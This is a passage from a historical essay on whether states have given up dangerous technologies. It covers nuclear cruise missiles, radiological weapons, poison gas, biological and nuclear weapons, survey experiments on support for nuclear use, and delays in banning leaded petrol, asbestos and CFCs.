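Russia later chose differently, announcing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, in 2018 as one of several weapons meant to overcome American defences, according to Scientific American's *Here’s How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* (2025). A failed test in 2019 led to a deadly recovery mission in the Arctic, as The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Successfully Tested Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Missile* (2025) reported, but Russia continued the programme.

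Russia says its nuclear-powered Skyfall cruise missile flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) reports that the missile used its nuclear propulsion in flight and made several manoeuvres to show that it could evade defences. Five days after the flight, President Vladimir Putin ordered preparations for the infrastructure needed to put it into service, SpaceWar reported. Nobody outside Russia had confirmed the claims about the flight when The War Zone published *Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Long-Range Test Claimed By Russia* (2025), and an order to prepare infrastructure is a step short of deployment.

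No treaty required Russia to follow the American decision of 1964, and it did not do so partly because the weapon had become more useful. When nothing could stop a ballistic missile, a low-flying alternative added little. Once Russia began to worry about American missile defences, it had a use for a weapon that might get around them. A state that gives up a technology as redundant may want it again when circumstances change, and its rivals may want it too.

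Giving up a technology also doesn't erase it. In *Technically Lost*, a post on his newsletter criticalmaas, Maas looked for technologies that humanity had lost for good and found very few. Knowing that something was once possible makes it easier to recreate, even without the designs. Pluto's guidance system outlasted the project and went into later American cruise missiles. But abandonment can still delay a technology's return, because skills can fade within little more than a decade of a production line closing. Maas notes that the United States forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads, and had to work it out again in the early 2000s.

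### Radioactive dust

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It seemed able to make ground impassable to an army or kill people in large numbers, and for a time it looked easy to manufacture. In May 1941 an American government committee listed it first among three possible military applications of atomic fission, ahead of submarine propulsion and the bomb.

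*Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, traces radiological weapons programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Iraq, and a more doubtful one in Egypt. The Soviet programme ran for about a decade from 1947, and Iraq tested three prototypes in the 1980s. The researchers found no evidence that any country had ever deployed such a weapon.

The reasons were mostly practical. A useful material had to give off strong gamma radiation and have a half-life of between several weeks and about a year, so that the ground stayed dangerous for long enough but not forever. The Americans chose tantalum-182, whose half-life is about 115 days. A stockpile would lose nearly nine-tenths of its radioactivity in a year, so the army would have had to keep replacing it. Nobody built a dedicated production line, because plutonium for ordinary nuclear bombs had priority. The American programme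 also lacked a convincing military mission and competed unsuccessfully for money with chemical and nuclear weapons. In the Soviet Union, the weapon lost senior advocates and faced similar competition. Health and safety concerns played a smaller part there.

Britain effectively lost interest once it had tested its own nuclear bomb in October 1952. The Lowy Institute's review of the book mentions the weapon's moral implications as well as its weak strategic effect. Moral concern may have played a part, but it is hard to give it much credit when an even more destructive alternative existed.

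Secrecy seems to have helped end the American programme. Kaplan's *Death Dust*, an interview with three of the book's authors, reports that American intelligence underestimated the Soviet effort, which made further investment look less necessary. A better-informed United States might have spent more. The low value of radiological weapons was enough to make both countries stop pursuing them, but the two failed to agree on a treaty banning them when they tried some two decades after losing interest.

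The case does support Maas's argument about hidden decisions. Two of the first three nuclear powers ran large programmes to build a weapon of mass destruction, and nobody had published a comparative study of them before Potter and his colleagues did. Even some senior inspectors who had worked in Iraq knew little about the Iraqi programme.

### Sweden, South Africa and the count of nuclear programmes

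Most states that considered or pursued nuclear weapons never built them. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 programmes, and says they abandoned most of them. Ten states have built a weapon, counting Israel, which has never confirmed it, and South Africa, which dismantled its weapons. That leaves 21 to 28, or about 70 percent, that did not build one.

The range reflects disagreement about what counts as a programme. Some researchers include any government that seriously explored the option, while others require a political decision to seek a bomb or work that only makes sense as part of a weapons effort. The looser definition makes restraint look more common because it adds governments that talked about a bomb and then dropped the idea. Maas also calls the cancellations voluntary, but some states stopped because of outside force or pressure, not their own restraint.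 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and inspectors dismantled what remained of Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure.

Sweden is a better example. It began studying the bomb in 1945, and by the mid-1950s its supreme commander publicly supported building one. A neutral country facing the Soviet Union could have used nuclear weapons to threaten an invasion fleet or the ports it sailed from. Opponents, including the governing Social Democrats' women's organisation, raised moral objections, and critics warned that a Swedish bomb would make the country a target for nuclear attack. Prime Minister Tage Erlander's government put off the decision. From 1958 it allowed research it described as protective, which left the option open without committing the country to a weapon.

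Sweden might have built the bomb if the government had decided in 1955, but the delay weakened support for it. During the 1960s military leaders lost enthusiasm because the bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces, and many officials expected American help if war came. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Danger was part of the public debate, and it helped delay the decision until the cost and the prospect of American help made the bomb look unnecessary.

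South Africa built nuclear weapons, so it is relevant here only because it later gave them up. The explanations offered for that decision have little to do with the danger of the weapons themselves. The country had completed six devices and was working on a seventh when President F.W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993. He explained that the threat had receded as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended, and that the weapons had become an obstacle to better relations with other countries. Some observers suspected that the white government also did not want to leave a bomb to its successors.

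### Weather as a weapon

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. The extra rain was supposed to wash out roads and bog down trucks. Critics feared that weather warfare could flood farmland and cause harm well beyond the battlefield. Defence officials told senators in 1974 that the results had been limited and impossible to verify.

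Newspapers exposed the operation in 1971 and 1972, and the flights ended in July 1972. The Senate called for a treaty the following year. This led to the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which states began signing in 1977. It prohibits hostile use of techniques that change the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects on another member. It does not prohibit peaceful uses or research. A small rainmaking operation might fall below its threshold, so it is unclear whether the convention would have outlawed everything the United States did in Laos.

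Maas credits treaties with ending the weather programmes of the Vietnam era, but the flights stopped almost five years before ENMOD opened for signature. The treaty may have made a return to weather warfare less likely, but it did not cause the original decision to stop. *Pulling the plug on a technology*, a Maastricht University article about the researcher Zahar Koretsky, emphasises public anger instead. In 1974 the United States was spending about $100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, on weather modification research and development. After the outcry over Vietnam, the government quietly withdrew most of the money, and by 2000 it was spending barely $1 million.

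That withdrawal of federal funding also shows how revulsion at a technology's military use can damage its civilian use, since farmers had wanted cloud seeding for their own purposes. Small-scale seeding against drought continued without the funding, according to Koretsky's preliminary results, so even in this case the technology did not disappear.

### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, a laser small enough for a soldier to carry could permanently blind people from far away. It offered a silent, cheap way to disable gunners, drivers and pilots. The International Committee of the Red Cross brought together experts to study the injuries and campaigned for a ban, arguing that blinding soldiers for life was excessively cruel. An army that introduced such a cheap weapon could also expect it to spread and be used to blind its own soldiers and pilots.

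Blinding laser weapons were close to use. In 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was offering one for export, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted system that it described as a weapon against enemy optics but critics said would blind people. The United States had opposed a ban, but in September 1995 the Pentagon adopted a policy against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and the next month it cancelled the army's system. On 13 October 1995 a conference in Vienna added a protocol banning blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on inhumane weapons. The protocol came into force in 1998.

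The protocol prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently and bars states from transferring them. It does not cover lasers used to measure distance, guide bombs or attack optical equipment, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. Armies could therefore accept the ban without giving up the laser uses that mattered most to them.

This is still the strongest of the five cases for the optimists. The laser weapon worked, at least two major powers had developed something like it, and governments agreed to stop before any army had used it widely. But it had only modest military value, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy can usually shoot him instead.

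### The objection that they were useless anyway

A sceptic can find a practical reason for each of these decisions: ballistic missiles replaced Pluto, the dust decayed, Sweden needed the money for aircraft, and nobody could prove that the seeding had caused the rain. On this reading, states give up dangerous technologies when they don't want them, and afterwards cite the danger as a respectable explanation.

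The table lists the cases in order, from the one that danger explains best to the one it explains least. It lists Sweden and South Africa separately because their reasons were so different.

| Case | How far danger explains the decision | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | To a large extent: the cruelty of the injury, and the risk to a state's own soldiers | Other weapons could do the job, and useful lasers stayed legal |
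| Sweden's bomb | To a fair extent: fear of becoming a target, and moral opposition | Cost, and hope of American help |
| Project Pluto | Partly: harm to allies, and fear of a Soviet copy | Ballistic missiles |
| Weather modification | Partly: public anger, and fear of wider harm | Results that nobody could verify |
| Radiological weapons | Very little | Rapid decay, and better alternatives |
| South Africa's bomb | Hardly at all | A smaller threat, and a wish to end isolation |

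So the objection holds for the cases at the bottom of the table and fairly well for those in the middle. It fails as a general rule, partly because danger can be one of the reasons a technology has little value. A missile that irradiates friendly countries is less useful to the leader of an alliance, and a cheap laser is less attractive to an army that expects to face one. This helps the optimists only a little, because these dangers were mostly to the owner or its friends.

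Calling these technologies "useless" also overlooks choices that could have gone another way. A state can pass up a technology worth having because it gives priority to another at the time. The United States lacked the capacity to produce radiological weapons because the government had decided to make plutonium first. American officials considered the Pluto missile unnecessary in 1964, but Russia wanted a similar one half a century later.

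In each case, though, the state kept another way to do the weapon's job or no longer needed that job done. The United States gave up Pluto while deploying ballistic missiles, and Britain gave up radioactive dust when it had the atomic bomb. These decisions did not make the world's arsenals less destructive. None of the five cases shows what a government would do if it had to give up the only technology that could secure a large advantage.

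The research group AI Impacts has tried to avoid the objection by looking for cases where people gave up something very valuable. Its *resisted technological temptations project* considers only restraint motivated by harms that the decision-maker would not bear, such as risks to other people, or by risks that the decision-maker did not believe in. It finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and that such trials for COVID-19 would have been worth a similar amount in total, along with 100,000 to a million lives saved.

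If the estimates are roughly right, people sometimes forgo enormous benefits, and a technology's lack of value cannot fully explain why they hold back. But these are estimates of what might have happened, and the geoengineering figure assumes that the technology would work. Drug companies and ethics boards, not governments, were the main decision-makers on vaccine trials. No one in these cases had to fear that a military rival would use the technology to defeat them. The group lists weapons only as plausible cases that it has not investigated.

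### Why the record misleads in both directions

Maas's point about forgotten decisions is a good reason to think that restraint is undercounted. But it may also be overcounted, because a researcher who looks for restraint will find it. And without a list of all the dangerous technologies that states considered, nobody can say whether 160 cases is a lot. Restraint would be normal if states considered 200 such technologies, but rare if they considered 10,000.

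Secrecy can hide a weapons programme as well as a decision not to build a weapon. In 1955, an American analyst relying on US intelligence could have concluded that the Soviet Union had little interest in radiological weapons, when it was in the middle of a decade-long programme to develop them. South Africa had working nuclear bombs for years before it admitted to them. Some states that appear to be holding back today may have programmes that have not been discovered.

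Motives are also uncertain. Officials who drop a failed project may prefer to say they acted out of conscience, which would make danger look more important than it was. Danger would look less important than it was if officials who were uneasy about a weapon objected to its cost because that was easier to defend in a budget meeting. For many programmes, the documents that could settle the matter are missing or still secret. While Potter and his colleagues were studying the British radiological programme, the government closed the relevant files in 2018 and reopened them in 2020, without explaining either decision.

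A list of abandoned technologies can also become outdated. A list compiled in 2010 could have counted the nuclear-powered cruise missile as a case of successful restraint lasting more than forty years, but that entry would have needed revision after 2018. Some entries on the present list may also need revision later.

Maas also mentions the "anthropic shadow", the idea that people can only study histories that someone survived. If a state had built a technology that killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence that states would refuse to build one.

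## Did states give up weapons after seeing what they did?

The officials who cancelled Project Pluto had to imagine what the missile would do to the people beneath it. Governments with poison gas, germ weapons or nuclear bombs had better evidence, from battles, tests and accidents, so these weapons are a closer precedent for a technology that turns out to be harmful. States have mostly refrained from using them, but seeing the harm was rarely enough to make states give them up. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after an accident had killed dozens of its own citizens.

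### Poison gas in the First World War

Governments restricted poison gas before any army had used it on a large scale. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague in July 1899, banned the use of projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The ban covered only projectiles, applied only to wars between its members, and lapsed if a non-member joined the war. Britain did not join until August 1907, as correspondence from the UK Foreign Office (1907) shows, and the United States never joined. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, argued that nobody could judge a weapon that did not yet exist, and that choking men with gas was no worse than drowning them by torpedoing their ship.

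On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. Germany could argue that this did not violate the 1899 Hague declaration, which banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas, because the gas came from cylinders. The attack left a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied front, but the German army had too few reserves nearby to exploit it.

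Five months later Britain tried the same thing at Loos, in northern France. Its troops released about 140 tons of chlorine ahead of an infantry attack, but the wind was weak and uneven, and in places the gas drifted back into the British trenches. It injured more than 2,600 British soldiers, seven of whom died. The army kept using gas but looked for ways to release it further from its own men, and British engineers developed the Livens projector, a mortar that threw drums of gas into the enemy's trenches. Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs, in 1917. By the end of the war gas had injured about a million people and killed perhaps 90,000.

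At Loos, Britain's gas harmed its own soldiers, and the army responded by fixing the weapon. The seven deaths were few compared with what commanders hoped to gain. Germany was also using gas, so if Britain alone had stopped, its soldiers would still have faced chlorine but couldn't have used it in return. The law offered little help, and under its own terms the Hague declaration stopped binding anyone when the United States, which was not a party to it, entered the war in 1917.

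### Why armies in Europe did not use gas in the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare" in war, but not making or storing them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to use gas against any country that used it first or had not joined the protocol. Italy had ratified the protocol before it sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas against Chinese forces from 1937.

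The armies that fought in Europe from 1939 had large stocks of gas but hardly used them on the battlefield. Nazi Germany did, however, murder millions of people with gas in its death camps. Scholars have offered three explanations for the armies' restraint.

One explanation for restraint is fear of retaliation. Germany had thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not know about. But in 1943 Hitler's experts wrongly told him that the Allies probably had nerve agents too, and Allied bombers could reach German cities. Britain and the United States had promised to answer gas with gas and had prepared to do so. In December 1943, German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas for possible retaliation. The leaking gas killed more than 80 servicemen.

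Richard Price, a political scientist, argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation. Britain and Germany also feared having their cities bombed, and each could retaliate, yet both bombed cities. Price thinks gas was different because it carried a stigma dating back to the Hague declaration. Governments had already condemned gas as a category, so each side saw using it first as a grave step that would need special justification.

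Jeffrey Legro looks at the armed forces instead. In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), he points out that the warring states had also accepted limits on submarine attacks and on bombing civilians, but those limits collapsed. He argues that an armed service pushes for weapons that suit its idea of how to win. German officers planned to win through rapid movement, and ground contaminated by gas would have slowed their own advance. Officers who disliked gas also neglected to prepare for it, which gave political leaders another reason to wait.

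British decisions fit the first and third explanations better than the second. In 1940 British commanders planned to use gas on the beaches if German troops landed. In July 1944, while German flying bombs were hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study drenching German cities with gas, and told them it was absurd to bring morality into it. The chiefs advised against it because they did not expect it to be decisive and thought Germany would retaliate. Churchill's request shows that he did not find gas unthinkable, so there was no taboo in the strict sense, at least for him. But Price could answer that the stigma helps explain why Churchill's officers had never liked gas.

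The threat of retaliation also explains much of the pattern of gas use outside Europe. An American government paper, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), listed the known uses of lethal gas. Outside the First World War, the users were Italy, Japan and Egypt. Egypt gassed royalist forces in Yemen in the 1960s. The table adds some later and contrasting cases.

| War | Could the target reply with gas? | Did its enemy use lethal gas? |
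|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | Barely | Yes |
| Germany against Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | Only weakly by the end | No |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1960s | No | Yes |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | Barely, at first | Yes |
| Syria's government against rebels, from 2012 | No | Yes |

The exception is the American war against Japan. By 1945, Japan could not have gassed American cities, and George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, suggested using gas against Japanese troops who were holding out, but the United States never did. President Franklin Roosevelt had publicly ruled out using gas first, and Japan could still have retaliated against China. The table also leaves out wars in which a state had lethal gas, faced a weaker enemy and did not use it, such as the American wars in Korea and Vietnam. Something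 other than the threat of retaliation in kind held the United States back there, though American forces did use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, as acknowledged in the 1969 paper.

### Later use, and the convention that banned possession

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops in the 1980s. Its commanders saw what gas did and concluded that it was helping them. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks in 1984, but other governments did little, and Iraq went on to use more gas. In March 1988 its aircraft gassed the town of Halabja, killing thousands of Kurdish civilians.

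The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, closed the main gap in the Geneva Protocol by banning possession as well as use. It requires members to destroy their stocks, and it created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to verify that they do. By July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last chemical munitions, members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared.

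A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can declare fewer weapons than it has. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after the nerve agent sarin had killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin again in 2017, and chlorine several times. Inspection and destruction greatly reduced Syria's arsenal, but they did not stop the government from using chemical weapons when it was fighting for survival against opponents who could not retaliate in kind.

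The latest findings come from Ukraine and involve tear gas, a much weaker agent. The convention allows police to use it but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had separately found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench. Early the next year, the OPCW (2025) reported CS in more grenades, and in soil and vegetation samples, from three incidents in October 2024. A third report in June 2025 covered seven samples, including the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*.

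Ukraine supplied the samples, and the OPCW did not say who had used the gas, as The Moscow Times (2025) noted of the second report. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other. By its own count, Ukraine had recorded more than 12,500 incidents involving Russian munitions by early 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. It had earlier told the OPCW that 2,862 of its servicemen had sought medical care. The United States separately concluded that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and imposed sanctions, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. The OPCW's three visits, however, confirmed only riot control agents.

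If the accusations are right, Russia has broken the convention by using tear gas, which carries the least stigma of any chemical weapon. Tear gas forces soldiers out of their trenches so that guns and drones can kill them, and its use is unlikely to provoke much outrage because police forces use it on crowds. None of the OPCW's findings in Ukraine involve nerve agents.

### The United States gives up biological weapons

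President Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 is closer to what optimists predict. The weapons had worked in trials over the Pacific in 1965, when American aircraft released live bacteria upwind of barges carrying monkeys and infected animals across a wide stretch of ocean. Japanese forces had also spread plague in China during the Second World War, and American officials had later given the Japanese scientists involved immunity in exchange for their data. Yet in its 1969 paper on chemical and biological warfare, the American government wrongly stated that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had used biological weapons in modern times.

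The decision began when Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of the programmes, according to a summary in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. People were already objecting to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and were uneasy after thousands of sheep died in 1968 near a site in Utah where the army was testing nerve agent.

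Nixon's explanation was mostly about danger. In his 1969 *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, he called the likely consequences of biological weapons "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable". He said they might cause global epidemics and damage the health of future generations. This harm would be shared, since an epidemic that began in an enemy country could spread to the United States or anywhere else.

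Nixon also had less high-minded reasons. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs, and that if anyone used them against Americans he would respond with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson advised the government that biological weapons were cheap, so developing them further would mostly help countries that could not afford a nuclear arsenal. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's case study *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to a mix of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

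When Nixon gave up biological weapons, which he thought added nothing to deterrence, he kept chemical weapons, which he thought did add to it. Two weeks before the announcement, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) set out the options and noted that people often treated the two kinds of weapon as a single category. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) separated them. It limited biological work to defensive research, but kept chemical weapons to deter attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Tear gas and herbicides remained available for Vietnam.

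The US renunciation of biological weapons went further than most. The United States destroyed its stockpile in the early 1970s, before any treaty required it and without waiting for proof that the Soviet Union would do the same. The danger of these weapons was a real reason to give them up, but having nuclear weapons made that decision much easier.

### The Soviet Union does the opposite

The American decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no system for verifying compliance. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

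The Soviet Union helped to write the convention, signed it and then expanded its programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed that the American programme continued in secret.

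The United States had stopped its programme, but Soviet officials didn't believe it and the convention gave them no way to check, which is how an assurance game fails. Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the Soviet programme, though. The Soviet Union could have asked for inspections but had long resisted them, and it didn't need biological weapons to deter the United States because it had thousands of nuclear warheads.

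In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. They moved production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, and the programme continued to grow during the 1980s. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. In 1994 a team led by Meselson published evidence that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the leak.

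Sverdlovsk meets the standard for sceptics fairly well, because officials knew what had killed people in their own city and continued the programme anyway. But the outbreak was a local disaster and didn't suggest that the programme would destroy the country, so we can't infer from it how the Soviet leadership would have reacted to a danger on that scale. The leadership also avoided the pressure that Nixon had faced, because secrecy prevented newspapers from reporting the real cause and any legislature from asking for a review. Although the Soviet Union developed and stockpiled these weapons, there is no good evidence that it used them in a war after signing the convention.

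### Why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, Truman told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. But he did not give up the weapon. The United States tested more bombs the following summer. After its Baruch Plan for international control failed, the country built an arsenal that reached more than 31,000 warheads in 1967.

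Deterrence is the usual explanation for why no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. It explains restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, each of which could have destroyed the other from the 1960s onwards, better than it explains restraint in wars against enemies without nuclear weapons. The United States fought such enemies in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, and accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam.

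Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a norm held American leaders back from using nuclear weapons. Some of her best evidence comes from officials who wanted to get rid of the norm, which they would not have needed to do if it had not constrained them. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, during the Korean War, record President Dwight Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreeing that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons. Tannenwald finds that the norm grew stronger over the following decades, until by the Gulf War of 1991 senior officials hardly considered a nuclear strike.

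The United States also had practical reasons to hold back in each of these wars. In Korea, American commanders had few good targets and wanted to save a limited stockpile for a possible war in Europe. During the Vietnam War, scientists studying the question for the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would do little against scattered troops in a jungle. They also warned that American bases would be easy targets if the enemy obtained such weapons. Before the Gulf War, Colin Powell, then the highest-ranking American officer, had his staff examine the use of nuclear weapons. He recalled that seriously damaging a single dispersed Iraqi division would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, and that the results unnerved him.

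T.V. Paul, another political scientist, calls the non-use of nuclear weapons a "tradition", which leaders follow because breaking it would damage their reputation and set a dangerous precedent. Leaders might break a tradition if the military benefit were large enough, whereas a real taboo should hold even when the weapon would be useful. Accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons could test whether non-use is a taboo, because they offer military benefits with fewer civilian deaths.

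### What Americans say they would support

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested how Americans respond when a nuclear weapon would be useful. Respondents read a mock news story about terrorists building a nuclear bomb in a remote laboratory in Syria, which the president could destroy with either conventional or nuclear missiles. The researchers varied each option's chance of success. About a fifth of respondents preferred nuclear missiles when the two options were equally effective, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. Press and colleagues concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. People who opposed using them seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other states might follow against America or its allies, which sounds more like Paul's tradition than Tannenwald's taboo.

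The next experiment increased the number of civilian deaths. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) recreated the choice Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a story in which Iran had attacked a US warship and Congress had declared war. The president could either send troops to Tehran, with an estimated 20,000 American deaths, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

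According to the researchers' own summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, 56 percent preferred the nuclear bomb to the invasion when the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians. In a separate group, which read that conventional bombing would kill the same number, 67 percent preferred the bombing to the invasion. The difference of 11 percentage points suggests a modest aversion to nuclear weapons.

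In another version the bomb would kill 2 million civilians. About 60 percent of respondents said they would approve if the president used it, which Scott Sagan called the study's most shocking result in Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). But this strike was the only one of the three air strikes that respondents liked less than the invasion, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. Some people who would have chosen the invasion were therefore willing to support the president if he chose the bomb.

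In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) used the same story to test how support for a nuclear strike changes with the number of American soldiers at risk. They surveyed 2,957 Americans in 2024. Each participant chose between continuing a ground war that the United States was expected to win and launching a nuclear strike that would end it sooner. The strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. The expected American deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one version of the story did not mention them.

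| Expected American deaths in the ground war | Support for killing 100,000 civilians | Support for killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

More than a fifth supported a strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers. Slovic and colleagues also found that people have trouble judging a large number of deaths without another number to compare it with. Unless at least 8,000 Americans were at risk, respondents were about as willing to kill 2 million civilians as 100,000. Later in the survey, the researchers offered everyone both strikes. Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon went up, apparently because 100,000 deaths now looked like the lesser evil. A president whose advisers present several nuclear options might be influenced in the same way.

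Support was lower in this study than in the 2015 study, even though more American lives were at stake. Only half of the participants chose the smaller strike with 40,000 lives at stake, compared with 56 percent in the earlier experiment with 20,000 at stake. The difference may not reflect a change in attitudes, because Slovic and colleagues did not use a representative sample. They recruited paid volunteers from an online platform and asked for equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

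Other surveys find much stronger opposition. UMass Amherst reports that in a poll of 1,500 US residents, half of them serving in the military or veterans, 83 percent said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area. *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024), from the university's Human Security Lab, dates the poll to July and August 2024. The question about legality did not ask people to weigh the strike against American lives, which made it easier to oppose. The Iran experiments suggest that many people would abandon this principle in a war.

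Foreign opinion may not be much of an obstacle to using nuclear weapons either. An article in Lawfare describes experiments in the United States and India in which 37 to 54 percent of respondents supported a nuclear strike by a foreign country. They were as willing to accept a strike by an ally or partner as one by their own government. However, none of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons.

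These experiments make it hard to argue that the American public has a taboo against nuclear use, but Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about officials. Unlike survey respondents, a president is responsible for the result and has to think about allies, escalation, precedent and his place in history. The experiments also imply that public opinion did not force presidents to hold back in wars against non-nuclear enemies. If a norm restrained them, it was mainly one that governments had developed themselves through decades of planning, argument and habit, and a president who did not share it might find little to stop him.

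### States stop using weapons long before they give them up

The United States last used lethal gas in battle in 1918 and destroyed its last chemical weapons in 2023. For most of that time, it kept them to retaliate against a gas attack. Nuclear weapons have followed the same pattern so far. More than eighty years after Nagasaki, nine states hold about 12,000 warheads, and most say they need them to prevent an attack.

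A state with a stockpile can hold back without trusting its rivals to do the same, because it can retaliate if they don't. This was the main reason well-armed powers stopped using gas against each other, though stigma and officers who found gas a nuisance also helped. The restraint never reliably protected people who could not retaliate. Large-scale biological warfare ended because Japan was defeated in 1945, not because it chose to stop. When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, it had tested them but not used them in war. Deterrence kept nuclear rivals from using nuclear weapons against each other, while in wars against weaker enemies, a norm against their use and doubts about their military value both contributed to restraint.

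Governments destroyed their stockpiles only when they had another way to deter an attack, or when inspectors could check that other treaty members were destroying theirs. The United States had another deterrent when Nixon gave up biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention provided for inspections, but the United States and Russia still took two decades or more to destroy their chemical weapons.

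## How quickly have governments withdrawn civilian technologies that proved harmful?

Governments have taken anywhere from a few months to more than a century to withdraw harmful civilian products. Withdrawal should be easier than disarmament, because a harmful product, unlike a nerve gas shell in a depot, keeps hurting people while it stays on the market. A government that bans a building material also rarely has to fear that an enemy will take advantage.

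The table measures each delay from the first credible warning to the formal end of sale or use. Which warning counts as credible is a matter of judgement. Choosing a later one would shorten the first two delays by decades but would not change the order.

| Technology | Credible warning | Early restrictions | Withdrawal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol for cars | 1924 | 1973, US rules to reduce lead | 1996 in the US, 2021 worldwide | 72 years, 97 years |
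| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931, British dust controls | 1999 in Britain, no worldwide ban | 101 years |
| CFCs (ozone-depleting chemicals) | 1974 | 1978, US ban on most aerosols; 1987, treaty | 1996 in developed countries, 2010 in developing ones | 22 years, 36 years |
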